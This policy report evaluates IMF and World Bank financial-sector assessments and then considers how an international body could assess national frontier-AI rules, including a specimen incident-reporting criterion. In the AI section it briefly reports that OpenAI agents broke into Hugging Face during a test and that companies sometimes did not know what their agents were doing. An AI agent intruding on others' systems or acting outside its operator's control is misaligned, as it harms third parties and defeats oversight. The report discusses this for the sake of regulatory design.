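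The FATF also creates some of the demand for this help, because countries on its grey list want to get off it quickly. The IMF's *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism (AML/CFT)* credits the thematic fund with helping Jordan and Uganda leave the list. Both governments had strong reasons to act anyway, but the help probably made it easier. Many of the FATF members that put pressure on a country through the list also pay for the experts who help it comply.

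The IMF received 48 requests for new work on money laundering in the year to April 2026, and some countries that did not qualify for donor support were willing to pay for it themselves. Defenders of this arrangement can cite this as evidence that governments want the help. Still, a finance ministry that would rather improve its courts or its auditing may ask for help with money laundering because that is what donors are offering.

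Donors may also influence smaller choices. The FSSF project in Congo covered the "gender dimension of financial stability" alongside inspections and capital rules. The IMF says it takes up newer subjects when they matter to the economy and countries want them. An outsider cannot easily tell whether Congo's central bank or the donors suggested including gender.

### What the evaluations found

The IMF commissioned SEO Amsterdam Economics, a research firm, to evaluate the current phase of the AML/CFT fund. Oomes, Corte Coi and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism Thematic Fund*, examined five of the fund's 123 projects in detail, including work in Egypt, Bhutan and Tonga. They interviewed officials and experts, studied IMF records and sent a survey to 309 people, of whom 101 replied.

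| Criterion | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Relevance to countries' needs | 3.5 |
| Coherence with other work | 3 |
| Effectiveness | 3 |
| Impact | 2.5 |
| Efficiency | 2.5 |
| Sustainability | 2 |

The evaluators describe the fund's score for relevance as very good and its scores for impact, efficiency and sustainability as less good. On average, more than 80 percent of survey respondents viewed the fund's relevance positively. That figure may be too favorable, because the respondents included IMF staff who provide the help, and officials who receive it for free have little reason to complain. The lower score for sustainability is more informative, because it goes against the interests of most people the evaluators consulted.

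Projects generally met their short-term targets, but the results were at risk of fading, partly because of high staff turnover, especially in countries with weak institutions. If a central bank trains ten inspectors and six leave for commercial banks, the country still has the new manual but few people who can use it. Turnover also weakens the argument that technical help builds lasting support for a standard, because the supporters may leave too.

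Oomes and colleagues also found that some governments were not very committed to the projects or had more pressing priorities. They recommended making each phase of help conditional on completing the previous one. They also wanted IMF staff to discuss more carefully when to make anti-money-laundering reforms a structural benchmark, a type of loan condition, partly to make governments more committed.

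Relying on requests also means that help may not reach the countries where money laundering does the most damage, because they do not always ask for it. The evaluators recommended concentrating on riskier countries and sectors but acknowledged this limit.

The IMF's own ratings are more favourable. It reported in 2026 that projects had fully or largely achieved 62 percent of their targeted outcomes since the phase began, and that the figure for completed projects was 79 percent. But IMF staff run the projects they rate, and an outcome rated as achieved when a project closes may not last. For example, a supervisor can adopt a risk-based inspection method and abandon it two years later when the trained staff have left.

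Outside evaluators reviewed the FSSF in 2023. According to the IMF's summary, they considered the fund well designed and supported its renewal, but the summary gives no scores or sample size. They made nine recommendations, including that the IMF take more account of how much help a central bank could absorb, divide large projects into smaller ones instead of committing all the money in advance, and monitor more closely whether countries followed the advice. In response, the IMF now usually limits a follow-up project to two or three subjects.

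Some of the achievements the IMF credits to the FSSF are draft laws, including a new banking bill in The Gambia, which the central bank's board approved in 2024, and a draft banking law in Guinea. Experts can write a good law in a few months, but parliament must still pass it, and the supervisor then needs the staff and the will to enforce it, even when that means fining a politically connected bank.

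### Present funding

WAM (2026) reports that the IMF spent $400 million on capacity development in the financial year to April 2026. The AML/CFT fund and the FSSF together account for perhaps 3 percent of that, judging by their recent size. Much of the rest goes to other subjects, such as taxes and public budgets.

FSSF spending fell from $7.1 million in financial year 2024 to $5.6 million in 2025. The IMF attributes the drop to first-phase projects and three resident advisers' terms ending, not to donors pulling out. By the IMF's latest count, the fund had twelve active country programmes, and five more were due to follow recent FSSRs.

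Support for the AML/CFT fund grew from eleven donors and $30.7 million in an earlier IMF factsheet to twelve donors and $37.8 million in April 2026. The IMF expected to have enough cash to continue projects until April 2027, but it was short of staff. Three regional adviser posts were vacant after retirements, and work for countries that paid for it themselves was taking up staff time.

A new fund covering both money laundering and corruption will replace the AML/CFT fund in 2027. Raising money for it may be harder. Britain, which has given to both the AML/CFT fund and the FSSF, announced in February 2025 that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027.

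## Whether the assessments changed what countries did

Goldsbrough (2006), in *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, put the average direct cost of a country's first FSAP after 2003 at $668,000 for the IMF and World Bank together, not including any donor-funded help with the weaknesses it found. Assessments also took up the time of countries' own staff. Officials in Japan said that about a tenth of their financial regulator's staff worked on the assessment at one stage. Several evaluators have tried to find out what governments did with the results. They can easily check whether a parliament passed a law, but it is harder to tell whether the supervisor enforced it, and harder still whether the enforcement prevented a crisis.

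### The two evaluations of 2006

David Goldsbrough's team at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office studied 25 countries in depth, tracing events from the assessors' recommendations through the domestic debate to any new law or institution. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2006) compares 50 assessments with what the Bank later did in the same countries. In spring 2005 the two offices also ran a joint, anonymous survey of national officials and IMF and World Bank staff. It reached 523 people, and 279 replied.

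After the FSAP, 14 of the 25 countries changed financial laws or regulations, and Goldsbrough found some evidence that the FSAP had contributed. Seven countries, including Ireland and Mexico, reorganised their institutions. The evidence was usually a statement by an official. Some of the reforms had started before the assessors arrived, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovenia had another reason to reform because they were preparing to join the European Union.

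Officials most often valued the FSAP as an independent second opinion. A finance ministry could use it to win over other agencies or the legislature, and in Germany it raised previously taboo questions about the insurance sector. The FSAP had the most influence where the government was already committed to reform.

Some countries made changes before the assessors came. Indian officials told the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group that the FSAP had found nothing new but that preparing for it had been useful. Changes made in advance don't appear in a count of implemented recommendations, because assessors do not recommend what a country has already done.

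The groups surveyed gave very different answers about how far countries had implemented the main recommendations. The last column shows the reason each group chose most often for a failure to act, excluding "other".

| | Largely implemented | In between | Largely not implemented | Most common reason for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities | 66% | 26% | 7% | Disagreement with the advice (28%) |
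| FSAP team leaders | 53% | 37% | 10% | Little political support (39%) |
| IMF mission chiefs for Article IV reviews | 42% | 26% | 32% | Advice too recent (44%) |
| FSAP team members | 37% | 35% | 28% | – |
| World Bank country directors | 11% | 33% | 55% | Little political support (50%) |

Only 14 World Bank directors replied, and the percentages in the first three columns fit the answers of nine people, so the differences between the larger groups are more informative. National officials were the most positive about their own record. They were also more likely than the other groups to say that the advice they had not followed was wrong, while the people who had given the advice more often blamed politics.

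The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group suggested that officials and staff might have meant different things by implementation. A government could pass a regulation and count the recommendation as implemented, while staff saw that nobody enforced it. The evaluators' own country reviews supported the staff's view. There had been many technical improvements, but in a number of cases the government had not carried out the key recommendations. The evaluators also made allowance for the short time since the first FSAPs, because restructuring a weak bank takes much longer than amending a regulation.

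### When a warning had no effect

Goldsbrough considered the Dominican Republic the most dramatic missed opportunity. Less than a year after the FSAP, a banking crisis began there at Banco Intercontinental, which had kept a large part of its deposits off its official books. The IMF's main report on the FSAP contained important warnings, but the staff who wrote the Article IV report did not pick them up, and neither did the Executive Board in its discussion. The assessors had also not made clear which of their recommendations mattered most, so the government then had to work out a plan of action with the IMF while negotiating a loan.

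The IMF and World Bank did not consistently use the assessments in their own lending either. Goldsbrough's team compared the FSAP recommendations with the conditions of IMF loans in seven countries. The two matched well in Cameroon, Ghana and the Dominican Republic but had little in common in Brazil and Jordan. In Brazil, the assessors were most concerned about the large federal banks and the quality of supervision, while the loan programme concentrated on selling the remaining state-owned banks. At the World Bank, 42 percent of the 50 FSAPs had a significant influence on the Bank's programme in the country. Another 24 percent either had no visible influence or conflicted with measures in the programme.

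After the FSAP began, the average number of financial-sector conditions in IMF loans rose from 3.2 per programme-year in 1995–2000 to 5.4 in 2001–03. The evaluators attributed the increase to problems in the countries' financial sectors, not to the existence of an FSAP. Investors added little pressure, since studies of ROSCs found at most a small effect on borrowing costs.

### The 2019 evaluation

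Lamdany, Takagi and colleagues (2019) examined the FSAP again in *IMF Financial Surveillance*, written for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office after the Board had made stability assessments compulsory for the largest financial sectors. According to the IMF, they drew on eight background papers and case studies of 14 countries. They considered the assessments high quality but found that the IMF's financial surveillance as a whole had an uneven impact.

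How much a country gained from an FSAP depended on how well it could assess its own financial sector. In low-income countries and some emerging economies, the FSAP was the main or only independent examination of the whole sector, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Bilateral Surveillance*. Elsewhere, officials mainly used the assessors to test their own analysis and to discuss policies they were considering. In the most sophisticated financial systems, where central banks already ran good stress tests, the evaluators saw diminishing returns from very expensive assessments.

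The advice seems to have mattered in some large emerging economies among the case studies. A background paper by Gerard Caprio, quoted by the IMF, describes China's 2011 and 2017 assessments as "critical input" into the authorities' decisions. Caprio also thought Nigeria's FSAP had helped strengthen the country's regulation.

Lamdany and colleagues wanted the IMF to keep regular compulsory assessments only for the five most systemically important financial sectors and to choose other countries by risk. That would have directed more assessments to countries where they could change something. The IMF's Board instead lengthened the compulsory list in 2021.

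### The IMF's figures from 2021

For its 2021 review, the IMF relied on a 2019 survey of national authorities. Almost 95 percent said they had partly or fully implemented the FSAP's recommendations. Teams conducting a later FSAP in the same country also checked whether it had followed the earlier advice, and found somewhat lower implementation rates outside the advanced economies and the 29 jurisdictions that then had compulsory assessments.

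The figure of almost 95 percent includes partial implementation, so it could count a country that wrote a regulation on banking groups but never inspected a group. In the 2005 survey, 66 percent of governments reported that they had largely implemented the advice, and adding the middle category would have raised that to 92 percent. The newer figure therefore does not show that governments had become more diligent since 2005.

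Authorities in the 2019 survey most often cited political obstacles as their reason for not acting on a recommendation. Those with systemically important financial sectors were more likely than the rest to dispute the advice, while the others were more likely to say they lacked capacity. These reasons call for different responses. A small central bank may need trained inspectors, but training will not help if a finance minister fears the owners of a large bank. The main FSAP report now includes the authorities' views, which should at least make it easier to tell a technical objection from a political one.

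### Why a high implementation rate does not prove influence

Even if every official answered honestly, the survey could not show that the FSAP caused the reforms. Suppose assessors recommend ten reforms, eight of which the finance ministry had already planned. If the ministry carries out those eight and ignores the other two, it can report that it implemented 80 percent of the advice, even though the FSAP changed nothing.

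The IMF acknowledges in its own review that advice may simply have "validated actions that the authorities were already planning to take". The rate can also understate the FSAP's influence, for example if a government rejects a recommendation but starts a useful debate about it.

Comparing countries that had an FSAP with countries that did not would not show whether the assessments caused reforms either. Most governments could choose whether and when to take part, and one that planned to reform its banks had more reason to volunteer, so its reforms might follow the assessment without resulting from it. Governments that expected a bad report could wait until they had fixed the worst problems. A better test would compare similar countries that wanted an FSAP at the same time but waited different lengths of time for reasons unrelated to their banks.

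Follow-up is also patchy. After an FSAP, Article IV reports normally list the status of its recommendations as the authorities describe it. In the year of an FSAP, 90 percent of Article IV reports discussed the conclusions of its stress tests, but only 47 percent did so a year later and 15 percent after two years. Follow-up was already weak in 2006, when Goldsbrough found that staff often ticked off measures on a list without asking whether the underlying danger had receded.

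### Rules on paper in Korea and Indonesia

Walter (2008), in *Governing finance*, compared the rules that four Asian countries had adopted with what their supervisors and companies then did, rather than asking governments whether they had complied. He examined bank supervision in Indonesia, corporate governance in Thailand, both in Malaysia, and both plus financial disclosure in Korea. Where the rules matched an international standard but behaviour did not, he called the result "mock compliance".

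Walter found that all four countries, to varying degrees, changed their laws but applied them loosely. Governments were under strong international pressure to adopt the standards, but the depth of the crisis had made real compliance very expensive for banks and companies. Families that controlled large firms also had much to lose from stricter disclosure and lending rules. Loose enforcement let governments satisfy foreign demands with less harm to these groups. Walter's method comes closer to the truth than a survey of officials, but it depends on the researcher's judgement of how strictly a supervisor should have acted.

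Korea's credit card crisis fits the pattern. By 2003, Korea had a single financial supervisor with much stronger powers than before the Asian crisis. Its FSAP had called for vigilance about household debt without singling out credit cards, while the IMF's Article IV report expressed less concern, as Goldsbrough noted. When LG Card, a large card issuer, ran out of cash late that year, the government pressed its creditor banks to rescue it. The authorities had good reasons to fear a sudden failure, but a bank that lends to an insolvent company because the government wants it to is not following the careful credit standards the Core Principles require.

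In Indonesia, some of the largest banks were still reporting weak loans as sound years after the government had promised the IMF stricter classification. In 2005, the central bank tightened classification again, partly by requiring different banks to give the same borrower the same rating. The reported share of bad loans at Bank Mandiri, the largest state-owned bank, rose from about 7 percent to about 25 percent within a year. Some of the increase came from poor recent lending, but much of it came from loans that stricter rules would have exposed earlier.

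### Whether countries with better grades have sounder banks

If following the Core Principles makes banks safer, countries with better grades should have sounder banks. The economists Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt of the World Bank and Enrica Detragiache of the IMF tested this in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (2010), with data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They turned each country's grades into an index of compliance and compared it with a measure of how close its banks were to failure, the Z-score:

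Z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

For example, a bank might earn 1 percent on its assets and have equity worth 9 percent of them. If its returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, its Z-score is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. Its return would have to fall five standard deviations below its average to wipe out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank.

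Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust relationship between the Z-scores and either the overall index or any group of principles. They also calculated a score for each country's whole banking system, in case good supervision mainly prevented many banks from failing together, and again found no relationship.

Earlier studies had been more encouraging. In a 2004 paper, Richard Podpiera, also an economist at the IMF, used grades from 65 countries and found that countries with better compliance tended to have fewer bad loans. In 2008, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache published a study with Thierry Tressel that measured banks' soundness by their financial strength ratings from Moody's, a credit rating agency. Banks had higher ratings in countries that did well on the principles about reporting accurate financial information to supervisors and the public. This result is plausible, but it may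 partly reflect a rating agency's preference for banks whose accounts it can trust.

None of these studies is a strong test of whether supervision works. All the banks in a country share the same supervisor and the same grades, so 3,000 banks provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent observations would. Countries may also improve their supervision because their banks are in trouble, which would make good supervision look useless or even harmful. And an index treats the principles as roughly interchangeable, although one serious gap can cause a banking system to fail even if it does well on the other 28. Goldsbrough warned in 2006 that assessors and officials already paid too much attention to the number of principles a country met.

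The figures for banks' health also depend on supervision. If Uzbekistan's central bank follows the assessors' advice and tightens its definition of a non-performing loan, Uzbek banks will look weaker even though they are not. A statistical study could then count this improvement in supervision as a failure.

### Iceland and Ireland before 2008

IMF staff completed an update of Iceland's FSAP in August 2008. They warned that the banks were vulnerable, particularly because the banks relied on borrowing in foreign markets. But the banks' reported capital was above the legal minimum, and the stress tests suggested that the banks could withstand the shocks the staff had chosen. Iceland's three large banks all collapsed in early October.

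A commission of inquiry set up by Iceland's parliament reported in 2010 that much of the banks' capital had not been real protection against losses, because the banks had lent investors the money to buy the banks' own shares. If those shares fell, the borrowers could not repay, so the capital disappeared just when the banks needed it. The commission estimated that these loans had financed more than a quarter of the three banks' capital. A stress test that started from the reported figures could not have revealed this.

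Kaarlo Jännäri, a former head of Finland's financial supervisor, reviewed Icelandic supervision in 2009. He found that Iceland's laws were broadly similar to those elsewhere in Europe but that its supervisor had too few staff and had been too timid in using its powers. In a 2011 study of the years before the crisis, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office criticised IMF staff for playing down the danger of Iceland's banking system, which had grown to almost ten times the country's annual output.

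Ireland received a favourable update in 2006. IMF staff pointed to high house prices and the banks' growing exposure to property, but considered the outlook for the financial system positive and thought the main lenders could absorb a range of shocks. Two years later the government had to guarantee the banks' debts, and it eventually spent about €64 billion rescuing them.

Patrick Honohan, who became governor of Ireland's central bank after the crisis, investigated what had gone wrong and reported in 2010 that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. They checked whether a bank had suitable committees and procedures but seldom challenged its loans, and when they found problems, they often did not insist that the bank fix them. He also thought that reassuring reports from international organisations had made the authorities more complacent.

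In the 2006 evaluation, Goldsbrough counted Ireland as a success, one of the countries where an FSAP had contributed to institutional change, because the assessment had influenced the debate on how to organise the new single regulator. Honohan later criticised the regulator that the FSAP had helped to shape. The evaluators were right that the FSAP had affected an institution, but they could not yet know how well the regulator would handle a property boom.

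Assessors also have reasons to soften a report. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reported that 53 percent of FSAP team leaders in the 2005 survey said something had limited or influenced their candour. Their most common concern was that negative findings could harm the country's financial sector. More than two in five of those affected had felt pressure from the country's authorities. The survey does not show whether assessors held back in Ireland or Iceland. Publication adds to the pressure to soften a report, because an assessor who publicly doubts a bank may start the run that the FSAP is meant to prevent.

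### Credit Suisse in 2023

The failure of Credit Suisse allows a similar, more recent comparison. The Swiss authorities arranged its takeover by UBS in March 2023, after customers had withdrawn very large sums. Credit Suisse's reported capital was still well above the minimum. IMF assessors had graded Swiss supervision against the Core Principles in 2014 and criticised the supervisor's heavy reliance on audit firms that the banks hired.

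Legal gaps remained when assessors graded Switzerland again in 2025. One well-known gap was that the supervisor could not fine a bank. After the failure, it had asked for that power and for rules that would hold senior managers personally responsible. The case suggests that a rich country can leave a weakness in place for years even after the IMF has examined its supervisor several times. It does not show that a fine or a different auditor would have saved the bank.

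### Law, supervisory practice and financial stability

There is fairly strong evidence that the assessments changed laws and regulations. It comes from a survey of officials and from individual reforms that evaluators traced from the recommendation to the final text. But an assessment alone seldom seems to have been enough. Usually someone in government already wanted the reform, or the country stood to gain something else from it, such as a loan or European Union membership.

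Assessments changed supervisory practice most clearly in risk analysis. After the FSAP, authorities in 11 of the 25 countries that Goldsbrough studied began to publish a financial stability report or to include stress tests in one. Officials in Germany, Ireland and Korea also said the FSAP had encouraged them to concentrate more on risks at insurance companies. A central bank can do this work with a few good economists and without offending anyone. Making a bank admit its losses or stop lending to its owner's companies is much harder, and the evidence of improvement in those areas is weak.

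No study has shown that FSAPs or better grades made financial crises less frequent. In 2005, 39 percent of national authorities with an opinion thought their financial sector had become less vulnerable since the FSAP, but only 6 percent of IMF mission chiefs agreed. Neither group could know what would have happened without the FSAP. Crises are also so rare that even a useful programme might show no clear effect in twenty years of data. The effect on stability is therefore unknown. Lamdany and colleagues similarly cautioned in 2019 that no major crisis had yet tested the IMF's reforms since the global financial crisis.

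## What an assessor of national AI rules would have to measure

FSAP assessors graded bank supervisors against principles written for bank supervisors. Frontier AI has no comparable standard for governments. By December 2026, governments, companies and outside experts had produced several sets of rules, but most describe what companies should do.

| | Written by | Addressed to | What an assessor could grade |
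|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Companies with the most advanced models | Documents and deadlines, but not one common limit on risk |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7 governments and the OECD | Companies | Whether a company answered |
| Seoul commitments | British and Korean governments, with companies | Companies | Whether a company published a safety policy and kept to it |
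| International network of AI safety institutes | The institutes themselves | Government testers | Nothing yet, as it develops testing methods |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies, led by France | Companies and governments | A few promises, such as channels for whistleblowers |
| White House accord | The White House and six companies | Companies | Whether each company has an auditor and a board committee |

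### The rules for companies

The EU's rules are the most detailed of these, and a law backs them. The AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. The code's safety and security chapter sets out ten commitments, from assessing a model's risks to reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission, this chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter could shape expectations outside Europe too.

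Some of these commitments would be easy to grade, such as the requirement that a company report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The limits on risk are harder to grade, because each company decides how much risk is acceptable and explains its choice. Two companies could set very different limits and both comply, whereas every Korean commercial bank in 1998 faced the same minimum capital ratio of 8 percent.

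The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these companies since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company can be fined just for refusing to provide information.

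The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Some concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But much still depends on what companies declare about themselves. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

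The other texts give an assessor less to work with. The Hiroshima framework is a long questionnaire about incidents, risks and safeguards, based on a G7 code of conduct with eleven actions. In *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) considered it useful for gathering information but wanted governments to make it compulsory. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety policies and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold. The companies set these thresholds themselves, as they do under the EU code.

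The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is one page long. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Each signatory promises to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

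In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An assessor could check whether they met those deadlines. However, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the results for two companies might not be comparable. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to establish standards, so they would be writing the rules for their own audits.

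### Promises by governments

The international network could eventually supply a common method. Nine countries and the EU founded it in 2024, and their institutes test models together and compare techniques. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, governments and developers promised to draw on the network's work to build a shared framework for evaluating models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

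The Paris Call also contains promises by governments to open secure channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. An assessor could check whether they have done both. But only six governments and ten companies had signed at first, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among them.

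Turning a code for companies into a standard for governments mostly requires redrafting it. The Basel Core Principles call for supervisors to limit banks' large loans, and an AI standard could similarly call for a regulator to make developers report incidents. Assessors could then check whether the regulator did so.

### Why a bank supervisor is easier to assess

Deciding which countries such a standard would apply to is harder. Every country has banks and some authority that oversees them, so assessors can grade Uzbekistan and Switzerland on the same 29 principles. But most frontier developers are in the United States and China, with a few elsewhere, such as Mistral in France. If assessors turned the EU code into principles for governments and applied them worldwide, they would have to mark most of the principles "not applicable" in most countries.

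Even a country with several developers may have no single supervisor to examine. A US executive order of June 2026 asks for, but does not require, about a month's access to advanced models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Among the states, Illinois requires safety audits, and California has passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An assessor would have to judge the federal and state arrangements together, much as the IMF's team did with American insurance supervision in 2010.

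Financial supervisors may disagree about which loans are bad, but they have an agreed formula for a capital ratio, and AI researchers have no equivalent number for how dangerous a model is. New models also appear every few months, while even the most important financial sectors have a compulsory assessment only every five years. Any judgement about a particular model would soon be out of date, so an assessor would have to grade the regulator's powers and habits.

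### What a country without a developer could be asked to do

A government with no AI developer in its country has little influence over the models its citizens use. The National (2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and the company switched off two of them for all users. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and others had warned that countries unable to build such models would have to choose between dependence and weakness. Under a fair standard, these governments would only have to do things they can do themselves.

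An assessor could measure how well a country controls its data centres and chips. A country that hosts large data centres could keep a register of them, require operators to identify their biggest customers, and check that advanced chips have not gone missing. The closest financial parallel is the offshore centre, a small economy that can cause harm abroad through the business it hosts for foreigners. These duties would matter a lot in perhaps a few dozen countries and little in the rest. Some governments would suspect that chip controls served American trade policy more than safety.

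Protection of model weights raises similar problems. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU code covers cyber, physical and insider threats. A host government could require the same protection in data centres on its territory. But a country that stores no valuable weights would have nothing to protect, and developers of open-weight models publish their weights anyway.

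Rules on deployment could apply in every country, since hospitals, banks and power companies anywhere may use AI. But governments disagree about what these rules should forbid, and a regulator often cannot inspect a foreign model. For example, the regulator can require a power company to keep a human operator in charge, but it may have to rely on the developer's description of how the model behaves.

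Incident reporting is the most promising duty to include in a universal standard, because any country can be a victim. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that months later, the European Commission still had no overall picture of such incidents and had learned of some from the press. An authority in a victim's country may hear of an attack before the developer's government.

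### A specimen criterion on incident reporting

The following criterion is an illustration written for this report, and no official body has proposed or adopted it. It is modeled on the Basel Core Principles, so it covers both the law and its use.

> Laws or regulations require companies that develop, operate or host advanced AI systems in the country to report every serious incident to a designated authority within five days of learning of it. The authority investigates reports, penalises companies that fail to report, and promptly warns other countries that the incident could affect.

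A serious incident would be one in which an AI system enters other people's computers without permission, escapes its operator's control, or contributes to a death or the failure of an essential service. Assessors would ask for this evidence:

- the law and a record of any penalties
- the authority's log for the past two years, with the dates on which each company learned of an incident and reported it
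- incidents known from victims, the press or foreign authorities, to compare with the log
- warnings sent abroad or, if the country has had no incidents, the results of a rehearsal

For grading, this single criterion stands in for a whole principle.

| Grade | When assessors would give it |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The duty covers all three kinds of company, reports normally arrive on time, and the authority acts on them and warns other countries |
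| Largely compliant | The system works, but a few reports are late or incomplete and the authority is correcting this |
| Materially non-compliant | The duty exists, but the authority misses many serious incidents or does not use its powers |
| Non-compliant | Companies have no duty to report, or no authority receives the reports |

An assessor could reasonably hesitate between the two middle grades for the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The specimen is weak on this second point, because its five days begin when a company learns of an incident. A company that monitors its agents badly could miss incidents and still comply. A full principle would need another criterion, on monitoring.

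Assessors would expect much less of Sierra Leone, whose leader took part in the Paris meeting, than of a country with large data centres. Sierra Leone might need a short law, a few trained officials and a list of foreign contacts.

### A six-part test from the financial cases

A good criterion is of little use unless someone can apply it. The financial cases suggest six conditions an institution would have to meet to assess countries against rules written elsewhere.

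| Condition | Evidence from finance |
|---|---|
| A universal institution recognises the outside standard | Once the IMF and World Bank Boards had recognised the Core Principles, staff could use them across almost the whole membership |
| It has a legal right to assess | Before 2010 any government could decline an FSAP, and the United States and China went a decade without one |
| It has a published method and trained assessors | Uzbekistan's supervisor could assess itself first because the criteria were public, but the anti-money-laundering pilot struggled to find experts |
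| It can obtain confidential information | Iceland's reported bank capital looked adequate shortly before the banks collapsed |
| Refusal has a cost | Korea risked losing a loan instalment, while the United States risked mainly embarrassment |
| Help is available | Donor funds paid for experts to work on weaknesses that assessors had found |

Grading against the Core Principles does not fully meet the test, because governments can still refuse to be graded. A scheme that fails part of the test is therefore likely to be weak in that area, but it may still work.

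No universal institution appears to have recognised any of the six AI texts. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 20 countries asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. President Trump rejected international control of AI on the same day. Canada has proposed a board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, but in December its AI minister would not confirm that the board would go ahead, according to *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (Global News, 2026). The Financial Stability Board also has limited membership, so a board modelled on it would still need a universal institution to reach non-member countries.

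The European Commission meets several of the conditions, but as an assessor of companies rather than governments. It has a legal right to investigate, and companies that refuse to cooperate can find it expensive. Its power over an American developer depends on the developer wanting to sell in the EU's large market, so a small country could not gain the same power by copying its rules.

Staff and method are weaker points. The EU began enforcement with a team of 38 (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. An outside assessor also cannot judge whether a government has followed a method that it keeps secret. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had to ask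 the president in September to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models.

Confidentiality may be harder to manage than in finance, where a leaked bank file can start a run. A leaked test report could show how to get round a model's safeguards. An assessor of governments would need less of this material than a regulator does. It could visit the regulator's office and confirm that officials had tested a model and acted on the results, without taking copies of the reports. Whistleblowers could provide a further check, and the AI Office has already opened a channel for them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

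Most governments could now refuse an assessment with little consequence, because no lender makes loans conditional on AI rules. Access to advanced models or chips could serve as the incentive instead, but the United States controls much of that access and could deny it for reasons unrelated to the standard. Countries would then have good reason to doubt that the assessment was fair.

Help would matter most to governments without an AI regulator. An average FIRST project's budget might cover drafting an incident-reporting law and running a first rehearsal, but it would not pay for the staff who have to answer when a company or a foreign government reports an attack.

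## United Nations bodies as possible assessors of AI standards

Nearly every state belongs to the UN and its main agencies, and some of these agencies already examine how well governments regulate an industry. The closest existing model for AI is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for international flights and audits the national authorities that enforce them. ICAO passes most of the six-part test for aviation, but no UN body comes close to passing it for AI.

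### How aviation audits became compulsory

The Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty with 193 parties, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The members elect a Council of 36 states, which adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object, and a country that does not follow one must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. The countries that ICAO audits therefore have some say in its standards, because they can vote for the Council and object to new standards, whereas Uzbekistan had no comparable say over the Basel Core Principles.

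For decades ICAO set standards but did not check whether governments applied them. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, partly because a Colombian airliner had run out of fuel and crashed near New York two years earlier. The FAA restricted airlines from countries that failed. From 1996 ICAO offered its own assessments, but only to countries that asked, and it kept the results confidential.

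In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities called for regular, mandatory audits. ICAO's Assembly, where each member has one vote, agreed in 1998, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in January 1999. The members set up the programme without amending the treaty, and each government signs a memorandum with ICAO that sets out the terms of its audits. The IMF also made its stability assessments compulsory without an amendment, but it began with 25 jurisdictions, while ICAO's audits covered every member.

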